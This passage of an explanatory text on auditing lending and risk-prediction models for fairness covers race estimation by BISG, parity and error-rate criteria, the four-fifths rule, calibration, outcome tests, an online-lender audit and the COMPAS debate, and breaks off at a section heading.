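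For each person who complained, the bank could give the department reasons for its decision, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had quite different credit files, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or because one had several credit cards and the other had one. Lenders can't always produce such reasons. When Agarwal and colleagues asked language models to justify mortgage denials, the reasons matched those of real lenders poorly. Telling the models to avoid bias also widened the gap between minority and White neighbourhoods in how often they gave "Other" as the reason, which an applicant can hardly contest.

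The inquiry is good evidence against the accusation that the bank held women to a different standard. It is weaker evidence on whether the standard was fair, because comparing people with equivalent credit files does not test whether the files themselves are a fair basis for lending. If mortgages are more often in the husband's name, wives will have thinner files and get lower limits under the same rule. Coots and colleagues identify a more general weakness of such regressions. Once an auditor adjusts for every input to a blind model, race and sex will have no remaining effect, regardless of which inputs the lender chose. The department did not publish its estimates or list the factors it adjusted for. It did warn that income and credit history reflect past discrimination, and that its finding did not mean women had equal access to credit.

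### Inferring race from name and address

To compare groups at all, an auditor has to know who belongs to them. American mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but the law bars most other lenders from asking. Auditors therefore estimate it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then uses Bayes' rule to update those proportions with the applicant's address:

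P(race r | surname, area) = P(r | surname) × P(area | r) / Σₖ P(k | surname) × P(area | k)

Here P(area | r) is the share of all members of race r who live in the applicant's area, and the sum runs over every racial group k. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated.

In an invented case with two groups, 30% of the people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The applicant lives in an area that contains 4 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.30 × 0.0004 = 0.00012 for B and 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 for A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is therefore 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00007), or 63%. An auditor can count this person as 0.63 of a member of group B or assign them to the more likely group. Coots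 and colleagues tried both approaches in their audit and got similar results.

Errors in these estimates tend to hide disparities because they mix the groups together. In the worked example, the lender approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. If an auditor mislabels a random fifth of each group, the people labelled B will consist of 800 from group B and 200 from group A, and their approval rate will be 74%. The rate for those labelled A will be 86%, so the measured gap will be 12 percentage points instead of 20.

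Real errors are not random. Because many Black and White Americans share surnames, the estimate for a Black applicant depends heavily on the address and is often wrong for those in mostly White areas. If such applicants are also more likely to get loans, the people still labelled Black will have an unusually low approval rate, which widens the measured gap. The net effect can still be a large understatement of the gap. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues studied small-business lending, where regulators use BISG to check compliance. They found large errors for Black Americans, which made racial disparities in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. The understatement was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones. They estimate that lending to Black borrowers would increase if regulators used self-reported race instead.

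## Equal approval rates and equal error rates

Once auditors know or have estimated each applicant's group, they can compare the share of each group that the lender approves. Demographic parity is the requirement that this share be the same in every group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The bar means "among", so the left side is the probability of approval among members of group A. In the worked example the two sides are 90% and 70%, so the lender misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

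The adverse impact ratio compares the same approval rates by dividing one group's rate by that of the most favoured group, here 70 / 90, or 0.78. The gap looks larger as a ratio of refusal rates. The lender refuses 30% of group B and 10% of group A, so members of group B are three times as likely to be refused. If it approved 94% of group B and 98% of group A instead, members of group B would still be three times as likely to be refused, but the adverse impact ratio would be 0.96.

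Both measures also depend on the threshold. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.9, it would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If it approved everybody, the ratio would be 1. As Atif and Giudici point out, such measures assess a model together with a decision rule, so a lender that becomes more cautious can make an unchanged model look less fair.

### The four-fifths rule

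A ratio of 0.78 is just below the 0.8 threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines give an example in which an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the White rate, so only the American Indian rate falls below the threshold.

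The agencies described the figure as a rule of thumb for spotting serious discrepancies, "not intended as a legal definition", and allowed exceptions both above and below it. Suppose a ban on applicants with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other White people. The ratio is 90 / 96, or 94%, but the agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is only 67%, but the agencies would not draw a conclusion from four hires.

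Courts give the four-fifths rule less weight than regulators do. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts rely more on tests of statistical significance. They criticise computer scientists for turning the rule into a metric called "disparate impact" and building it into fairness software. The metric they examine also divides by the majority group's rate, whereas the original rule divides by the highest rate of any group. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) similarly criticises machine-learning research.

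A low ratio alone does not establish discrimination, because it does not show what caused the gap or whether the cause is justified. *Wards Cove* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were not White and most of the people in other jobs were. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific employment practice responsible. Justification was at issue in *Griggs* (1971), where the Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, because these requirements excluded more Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance.

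A high ratio does not rule out discrimination either. Suppose two groups are equally risky and a lender would approve 90% of each, but because of race it rejects one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise approve from one group. That group's approval rate falls to 81%. The lender has plainly discriminated, but the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold.

The rule's official standing weakened in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unlawful, partly because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The office acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect. Its opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*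 (2026). The federal Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review.

The Guidelines cover employment and have never governed lending. In credit, the CFPB removed the "effects test" for disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under a separate statute, the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains.

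### What equal approval rates allow

A practical advantage of demographic parity in lending is that an auditor can check it using only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the check does not require that information.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and credit both to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. One is that it restricts how many people a lender approves in each group, but not which people. Suppose the lender in the worked example selects carefully in group A, as before, but picks 900 members of group B by lottery. Both approval rates are now 90%, but on average 360 of the people approved in group B default, compared with 180 in group A. The lottery also refuses 30 of the 300 safest applicants in group B and approves 270 of the 300 riskiest. This can happen without ill will, because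 a lender with few past borrowers from group B may have a model that does little better than a lottery for that group.

Approving a loan can also harm the applicant if they later default. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) argue that the total harm from a default, including psychological harm, is likely to be much greater than the harm from being turned down.

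The other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve the 75% of group A and the 60% of group B who will repay, violating demographic parity by 15 percentage points. Its adverse impact ratio would be 0.8, the minimum that satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Defenders of demographic parity reply that the recorded base rates may reflect injustice. Sometimes the records are wrong. When the lender's staff recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters, the group's recorded base rate was 48%. The gap with group A appeared to be 27 points, but 12 of those points resulted from these false records. In other cases, the records are right but unfair treatment helped produce the outcomes they record, as when borrowers were steered into subprime loans. Even a perfect predictor would then pass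 on the effects of that treatment.

This is a good reason not to treat a gap in base rates as deserved, but a weaker reason to equalise loan approvals, because a borrower who cannot afford the payments will default regardless of why they cannot afford them. The case for demographic parity is stronger where a mistaken approval does the recipient little harm, as with an offer of extra medical care.

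### Comparing similar applicants

A compromise is to compare approval rates only among people who are alike in relevant ways. Conditional demographic parity requires equal approval rates among applicants with the same values of some chosen characteristics, X:

P(approved | group A, X = x) = P(approved | group B, X = x), for every x

Conditional demographic disparity is the gap that remains after this adjustment. Suppose some applicants in the worked example have a steady job and others don't.

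| | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 800 | 94% | 500 | 84% | 10 points |
| No steady job | 200 | 74% | 500 | 56% | 18 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 70% | 20 points |

Weighting each row by its total number of applicants gives an average gap of 12.8 points. The other 7.2 points arise because fewer members of group B have steady jobs.

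Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues consider this a promising measure for financial services, because it compares similar people and does not require a complicated causal model. But it is difficult to choose which characteristics to compare people on. If the auditor compares people with the same score, the gap disappears for any lender with a single threshold, even one whose score is a crude proxy for race. If the auditor uses too few characteristics, the measure counts differences in risk as unfairness.

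Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues also note that the measure treats the chosen characteristics as if bias had not affected them. Women have poorer employment outcomes than men on average, for a range of reasons, and an auditor who compares men and women with equal incomes ignores those reasons. Hurlin and colleagues suggest letting an algorithm sort applicants into groups with similar risk, so that the analyst does not have to choose the important variables in advance, but someone must still decide which differences a lender may legitimately act on.

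The adjustment can harm the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history. Charging both the same price satisfies the conditional criterion, but women pay more than their risk warrants.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people by what they eventually do. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan:

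P(approved | repays, group A) = P(approved | repays, group B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who will default, which means equal false positive rates:

P(approved | defaults, group A) = P(approved | defaults, group B)

The lender in the worked example satisfies neither. It approves 96% of group A's repayers and 85% of group B's, so a repayer in group B is almost four times as likely to be refused as one in group A. It also approves 72% of group A's defaulters but only 47.5% of group B's. The lender's scores are accurate and its threshold is the same for everyone, so unequal error rates don't prove that a score is biased. The true positive rates differ because 15% of group B's repayers have a score of 0.3, which is below the threshold, compared with 4% of group A's.

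Both criteria are attractive mainly because they permit a perfect predictor, which would approve every repayer and no defaulters in either group. They also reveal careless selection that equal approval rates can hide. The lottery for group B gave both groups an approval rate of 90%, but it would approve 90% of group B's repayers and 90% of its defaulters, compared with 96% and 72% in group A. Hardt and colleagues add that the criteria shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which then has a reason to collect better data about that group.

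Equal opportunity is the weaker requirement because it places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default. It fits the view that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan. Hurlin and colleagues report that Kozodoi and colleagues recommend comparing error rates in credit scoring because this accounts for the different costs of the two kinds of mistake.

These criteria rely on the recorded outcome being correct, which is their greatest weakness. Suppose that everyone got a loan for a period, and that staff again recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters. An auditor then uses these records to test the lender's usual rule of approving people with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Group B's measured true positive rate is still 85%, because the recording errors are equally common among repayers at every score. Its measured false positive rate rises from 47.5% to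 56%, which narrows the gap with group A by about a third, although no decision has changed.

Other errors can hide a gap altogether. If the staff misrecorded only the 90 repayers with a score of 0.3, the lender would approve every recorded repayer in group B. The group's measured true positive rate would be 100%, and the lender would seem to favour group B.

Lenders also don't know whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so they cannot calculate error rates exactly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues would consider error-based criteria where there is no selection bias or history of discrimination, and they think conditional demographic disparity is probably better in other cases.

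Hardt and colleagues proved a further limit of any criterion that uses only group membership, scores or decisions, and outcomes. Two situations that people would judge differently can produce identical statistics, so no such criterion can tell them apart. For example, one lender might refuse people because of missed payments and another because of where they live, yet both could have the same table of outcomes. To distinguish them, an auditor has to examine the inputs and how they came to be related to repayment.

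### How large a gap has to be

Approval rates differ by chance even when a lender treats two groups identically. A common check is the chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers with those expected if group made no difference. Suppose a lender approves 18 of 20 applicants from group A and 14 of 20 from group B. These are the familiar rates of 90% and 70%. With no difference between the groups, the best guess would be 16 approvals and 4 refusals in each. For each of the four numbers, the test squares the difference between observed and expected, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results:

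2²/16 + 2²/4 + 2²/16 + 2²/4 = 2.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and analysts conventionally call a gap significant when its value passes that limit. The value for this gap is below the limit. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same two rates give a value of 125, which chance can't plausibly explain. The adverse impact ratio is 0.78 in both cases.

With n applicants in each group and an overall approval rate p, a gap is significant when it exceeds about 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to an overall approval rate of 80%.

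| Applicants in each group | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 points |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points |

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so it often raises false alarms. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups had no underlying difference. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 75%. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a White one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the White rate. The agencies still preferred the ratio as their main guide, because in small samples a significance test often misses even a large real difference.

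In large samples, even a small gap in approval rates can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 80.6% and 79.4% differ significantly, though few people would call the gap serious. A significance test shows only whether chance is a plausible explanation, so an auditor still has to consider the gap's size and cause.

Hurlin and colleagues extended the chi-squared test to the other fairness criteria. Their method sorts applicants into classes, compares the groups within each class, and adds up the results:

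F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected, summed over all classes

Demographic parity has a single class containing everyone. Equal opportunity also has one class, the repayers, while equalized odds has two, the repayers and the defaulters. Conditional demographic parity has a class for each set of similar applicants. The limit for significance rises with the number of classes. In the worked example, the repayers contribute 49.8 and the defaulters 37.7, for a total of 87.5. The limit for two classes is 5.99, so the lender clearly fails equalized odds.

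The researchers applied their tests to 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. The researchers built six types of model and tested each against six criteria. When the models included the borrower's sex, most combinations of model and criterion failed. Without it, most passed, but a neural network still failed on demographic parity, with a p-value of about 0.01. If there were no real difference in approval rates between men and women, a gap at least as large would arise about 1% of the time.

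Small technical choices also affected the results. One decision tree passed most of the tests, but a second, trained with slightly different settings, failed nearly all of them. The second tree's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.89 for the first. A lender that retunes its model therefore needs to test it again.

Passing such a test does not prove that a model is fair. In a sample of 310 women and 690 men with an overall approval rate of 70%, a gap has to exceed about 6 percentage points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real gap of 4 or 5 points. Hurlin and colleagues also tested these models on the same loans used to build them, so the results may not show how the models would treat new applicants. With 36 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about two to fail by chance even if every model were fair.

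### A gap in mortgage approvals

In the New York mortgage figures for 2022, the disparity looks much larger by some measures than by others. If every applicant who was not denied counts as approved, the approval rates were 83.0% for Black applicants and 90.5% for White applicants, a gap of 7.5 points. The adverse impact ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, yet lenders denied Black applicants 1.8 times as often as White applicants. These figures are not adjusted for differences in risk.

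The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's national estimate of 1 to 2 percentage points controls for credit scores and other observable risk factors. Few lenders could detect a gap this small in their own records. With an approval rate of about 90%, a lender would need roughly 7,000 applicants in each group for a 1-point gap to be statistically significant.

The adjusted figure may overestimate unfair treatment, because the data lack some risk factors, or underestimate it, because credit scores can reflect earlier discrimination. It also leaves out people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

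## Scores that mean the same risk in every group

Another way to compare groups is to check whether a given score represents the same risk in each of them. A lender that takes a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance of repayment needs that figure to be right for everyone who gets it. Calibration within groups is the requirement that people with the same score repay at the rate the score states, whatever their group:

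P(repays | score = s, group A) = P(repays | score = s, group B) = s, for every score s

The score in the worked example is calibrated within groups, because 90%, 60% and 30% of applicants at the three scores repay in both A and B. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use a looser definition, which requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in every group but doesn't require that rate to match the score. They point out that a score that ranked everyone in reverse order of risk could satisfy this definition.

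Predictive parity concerns decisions instead of scores. It requires an equal repayment rate among the approved members of every group:

P(repays | approved, group A) = P(repays | approved, group B)

The lender approves 900 people in group A, of whom 80% repay, and 700 in group B, of whom 72.9% repay. It therefore fails predictive parity, although its score is perfectly calibrated and its threshold is the same for everyone. The gap arises because two-thirds of the approved applicants in group A score 0.9, compared with 43% in group B.

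Some researchers also use "calibration" to mean predictive parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the two criteria are equivalent if a score has only two values, such as "low risk" and "high risk", but that splitting a score with more values at a threshold generally breaks predictive parity.

The lender could restore predictive parity by refusing 250 of the 400 people in group B who score 0.6. Of its remaining 450 borrowers in group B, 80% would repay, the same share as in group A. But the lender would be refusing people in group B whom it would approve if they were in group A.

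### Averages above a threshold

A threshold is the lowest chance of repaying that a lender will accept. In the worked example, the marginal borrower, who is right at the threshold, has a 0.6 chance of repaying in both groups. The repayment rate among approved applicants is an average that also includes people far above the threshold. If risk is distributed differently in each group, these averages usually differ even when the threshold is the same. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

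*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to show how success rates can mislead. Suppose that each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. An observer who saw only these success rates might conclude that the officers needed less evidence to search Black drivers, although they applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

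### Becker's outcome test

Inframarginality undermines a popular test of discrimination proposed by the economist Gary Becker. Becker reasoned that a lender prejudiced against a group would approve only its safest applicants and pass up profitable loans to the rest. Loans to that group should then default less often than other loans. The R Street Institute's *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* concludes that there is no problem if a group's default rate is the same as or higher than other groups'.

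In the worked example, the test wrongly suggests that the lender demands more of group A, because group A's borrowers repay more often. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the lender refuses half of the 400 middle applicants in group B because of their group. It then approves 500 people in group B, of whom 390, or 78%, repay. This is still below group A's 80%, so the test does not detect the discrimination against group B, although the lender has turned away 200 people it would have approved in group A.

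Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce false alarms by inferring discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among those approved. If the lender in the example required a score of 0.9 from group B and 0.6 from group A, it would approve 30% of group B and 90% of group A. Of those approved, 90% of group B would repay, compared with 80% of group A. The test would detect this discrimination, but it would still miss the lender that refused half of group B's middle applicants.

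Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive result is correct if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. The worked example meets this condition, because Group B's share falls from 75% of applicants at 0.3 to 57% at 0.6 and 33% at 0.9. Data from an online lender, law schools, bail decisions and police stops came close to meeting it. The condition can fail when good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in one group than in the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's hypothetical cases, a lender with a single 50% threshold approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other. Of those approved, 67% of the first group and 62% of the second repay, so the combined test would give a false positive. This could happen in real lending, partly because thin credit files make risk harder to judge in some groups.

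All these tests have trouble accounting for people who never got a loan. Tootell, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, made this point against Becker in the *New England Economic Review* in 1993. If a lender refuses good applicants in minority neighbourhoods but treats everyone else alike, the loans it makes can have identical default rates across groups. Default data miss this discrimination because they leave out the refused applicants.

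A more direct approach is to study borrowers who only just qualified. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) did this at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom, where applicants were assigned to loan examiners almost at random. Because some examiners were more lenient than others, the researchers could estimate the profit on these borrowers. Measured by long-run profit, the lender was biased against immigrants and older applicants. A short-run measure that the firm used to evaluate its examiners showed no bias.

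### Comparing profits

When a lender sets a separate interest rate for each borrower, an auditor can compare profits instead of repayment rates. Suppose the lender aims to earn 5 cents on every dollar and loses the whole dollar if the borrower defaults. At a repayment probability of p, it needs an interest rate r that satisfies

p·r − (1 − p) = 0.05.

This gives an interest rate of about 17% for borrowers with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 75% for those with a 0.6 chance. The rates are very high because so many people in the example default. With this pricing, the lender earns an average of 5 cents per dollar lent to each group, whatever its mix of safe and risky borrowers, even though repayment rates still differ between groups.

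If the model wrongly gives group B's middle borrowers a score of 0.65, the lender charges them about 62% interest and loses 3 cents per dollar lent. An unusually low profit on one group therefore suggests that the lender charged its members too little for their risk, and an unusually high profit suggests that it charged them too much. This inference holds only if the lender wants the same return from everyone. Many lenders want a higher return on riskier loans, so an auditor has to check for that.

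### Redlining with a calibrated score

Calibration does not prevent deliberate discrimination. Redlining was the practice of refusing loans in whole neighbourhoods, which shut out creditworthy minority applicants who lived there. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a lender could do much the same with a calibrated score based only on the applicant's postcode.

| True chance of repaying | A, North | A, South | B, North | B, South |
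|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 590 | 10 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 260 | 40 | 160 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 300 |
| All applicants | 900 | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Repayment rate | 78% | 48% | 78% | 48% |

The lender scores everyone in North 0.78 and everyone in South 0.48. Both scores are calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South, so group A's approval rate stays at 90% and group B's falls from 70% to 40%. It refuses 300 people in group B who have a 0.9 or 0.6 chance of repaying and whom it would have approved using its original score.

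The lender now satisfies predictive parity, because 78% of its borrowers repay in each group. Becker's test detects no discrimination, and neither does a regression that adjusts for neighbourhood. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also warns that such a regression can miss discrimination. The policy reduces the lender's earnings from 860 units to 728, and this sacrifice of profit is what Becker meant by discrimination, whether the cause is prejudice or ignorance.

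The AUC also falls, from 0.76 in both groups to 0.57 in A and 0.65 in B. But an outsider who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether the lender ignored useful information or never had any. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates this with a court that wants to release every white defendant. The court detains anyone with more than a 30% risk of reoffending. It uses full records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the white average of 20%. The court therefore detains only the Black defendants rated at 40%, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

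Thin credit files can have a similar effect without any intent to discriminate, because they also pull scores towards the group average. The scores stay calibrated, so a calibration check does not reveal the problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether fairness always requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) considers a yes-or-no prediction of whether a parolee will reoffend. It argues that a judge can use the prediction without wrongful discrimination if the error rates are equal for women and men, even if the prediction is calibrated only for women.

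### An audit of an online lender

A model that never receives race or sex can still be calibrated within groups. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that this often happens by default if the other inputs reveal enough about group membership. Coots and colleagues investigated whether it held for personal loans from an automated online platform.

The platform gave the auditors data on 79,251 unsecured three-year loans made in 2019, including the borrowers' monthly payments and every input to its risk model. Outside auditors rarely get such access. The audit used estimates of the borrowers' race and sex based on names and addresses.

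The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which a loan's future payments are worth the amount lent. They pooled each group's payments and calculated one annual return per group. The table converts the study's default rates to repayment rates. APR is the annual cost of a loan to the borrower, including fees.

| Borrowers | Share of loans | Repaid | Average APR | Lender's annual return |
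|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 89.3% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 10.4% | 86.6% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 87.6% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 89.4% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Women | 39.6% | 89.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 43.4% | 88.2% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher rates than White borrowers on average, but the difference did not cover the lender's greater losses on their loans. Men paid almost the same rates as women despite defaulting more often. By the profit test, the lender's prices favoured Black borrowers and men relative to their risk.

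Risk aversion does not explain why the lender earned less from Black borrowers and men. The lender deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans, so it could have earned less from these two groups without any error in pricing if they had been safer than other borrowers. But they were riskier. The lender's target returns for them were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to them.

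Shopping around could also explain the gaps. If Black borrowers and men were more likely to turn down expensive offers, the loans they accepted would be less profitable. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained. The estimate extrapolated a pattern found among borrowers to people who never took a loan.

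The remaining possible cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs, without race or sex. This blind model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly understated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overstated women's. The platform's own model appeared to make the same errors, because among borrowers with the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

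Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected its calibration in every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but the predicted effects on applicants were much larger.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

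The researchers stress that the profit test covers pricing, not refusals. If a lender rejected minority applicants at random and offered fair terms to the rest, the returns would still look equal. Errors in the estimates of race may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were. The audit covers one lender, but the researchers cite other studies that found similar errors in consumer credit scores.

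The timing of the loans also calls for caution, because three-year loans made in 2019 ran through the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' ability to repay in ways no model could have predicted. Tootell warned that unless actual defaults cover a very long period, they are not a reliable guide to the risk a lender could foresee.

By contrast, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that mortgage lenders overcharged minority borrowers, and that online lenders' algorithms did so 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The researchers suggest that lenders may have exploited weak competition or charged more to people who seemed unlikely to shop around. The personal-loan audit therefore does not show that lenders in general favour Black borrowers.

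### Blindness or equal terms

In the audit, the idea that a lender should ignore race and sex conflicts with another idea of equal treatment, that people with the same risk should get the same terms. Coots and colleagues argue that unequal terms for equal risk could count as disparate impact under American law, but that using race or sex to correct them would be disparate treatment. The CFPB no longer accepts the disparate-impact part of that argument for the credit statute.

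The argument for using group membership is that a score that ignores it can hold groups to different standards without anyone noticing. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give a medical example in the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than White Americans of the same age and body mass index. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, and the estimate ignores race, they will in effect screen White patients at a true risk of 1% and Asian patients only at 3%. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has the same problem with sex. In one Florida county, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court has upheld the practice because it improves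 accuracy.

Part of the case for blindness is that using group membership can be unfair to individuals. A score that includes race is right on average for Black borrowers, but it penalizes each of them for defaults by other people with similar files. The extra risk may result from past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that race-specific scores can encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that separate scores for men and women can weaken trust in the courts.

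Which groups benefit when a model leaves out race and sex depends on the case. At this lender, leaving them out helped Black borrowers and cost women money, so adding both to the model would have helped one disadvantaged group and hurt another. A lender might avoid this choice by finding a permitted input that accounts for the differences in risk that the model misses. One possible explanation for those differences is that borrowers vary in whether friends or family can help them through a financial crisis, which a credit file does not record. But Coots and colleagues do not know which facts would fully explain the differences, or whether lenders could collect them.

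## Why the fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS treated both races alike. Both sides used records from Broward County, Florida, and calculated correctly, but they measured different things, and the results could not have been equal for both races on both measures.

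COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared these ratings with new arrests over the next two years. The table combines medium and high ratings, as that analysis did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
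| Rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

In lending terms, avoiding rearrest corresponds to repaying, and a low rating corresponds to approval. The true positive rate is therefore 55% for Black defendants and 77% for White defendants. ProPublica treats a high rating as the positive result, so it reports the remaining 45% and 23% as false positive rates.

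ProPublica's case rested on these error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that Northpointe argued for predictive parity instead. Defendants rated medium or high risk were rearrested at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, checked calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found rearrest rates of 56% for Black defendants and 53% for White defendants at medium risk, and 75% and 73% at high risk. The gap at low risk was wider, at 6 percentage points.

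Each side's figures have weaknesses. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had built this scale for people under supervision after a conviction, not for people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica should not have merged medium with high. Merging them does not explain the gap in error rates, though, because Chouldechova found a gap at every cutoff. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in the data set that had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the rearrest rates among people with a given rating, but it had little effect on the error rates.

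Error rates matter because a rating has consequences. Suppose a medium or high rating added a year to a sentence. A formula that Chouldechova derives implies that, among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 78 days more than White defendants.

Equalising the error rates would have meant that the same rating no longer indicated the same risk for both races. If COMPAS had made mistakes about Black defendants at the same rates as about White defendants, 70% of the Black defendants rated medium or high would have been rearrested, compared with 59% of the White defendants.

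### Chouldechova's identity

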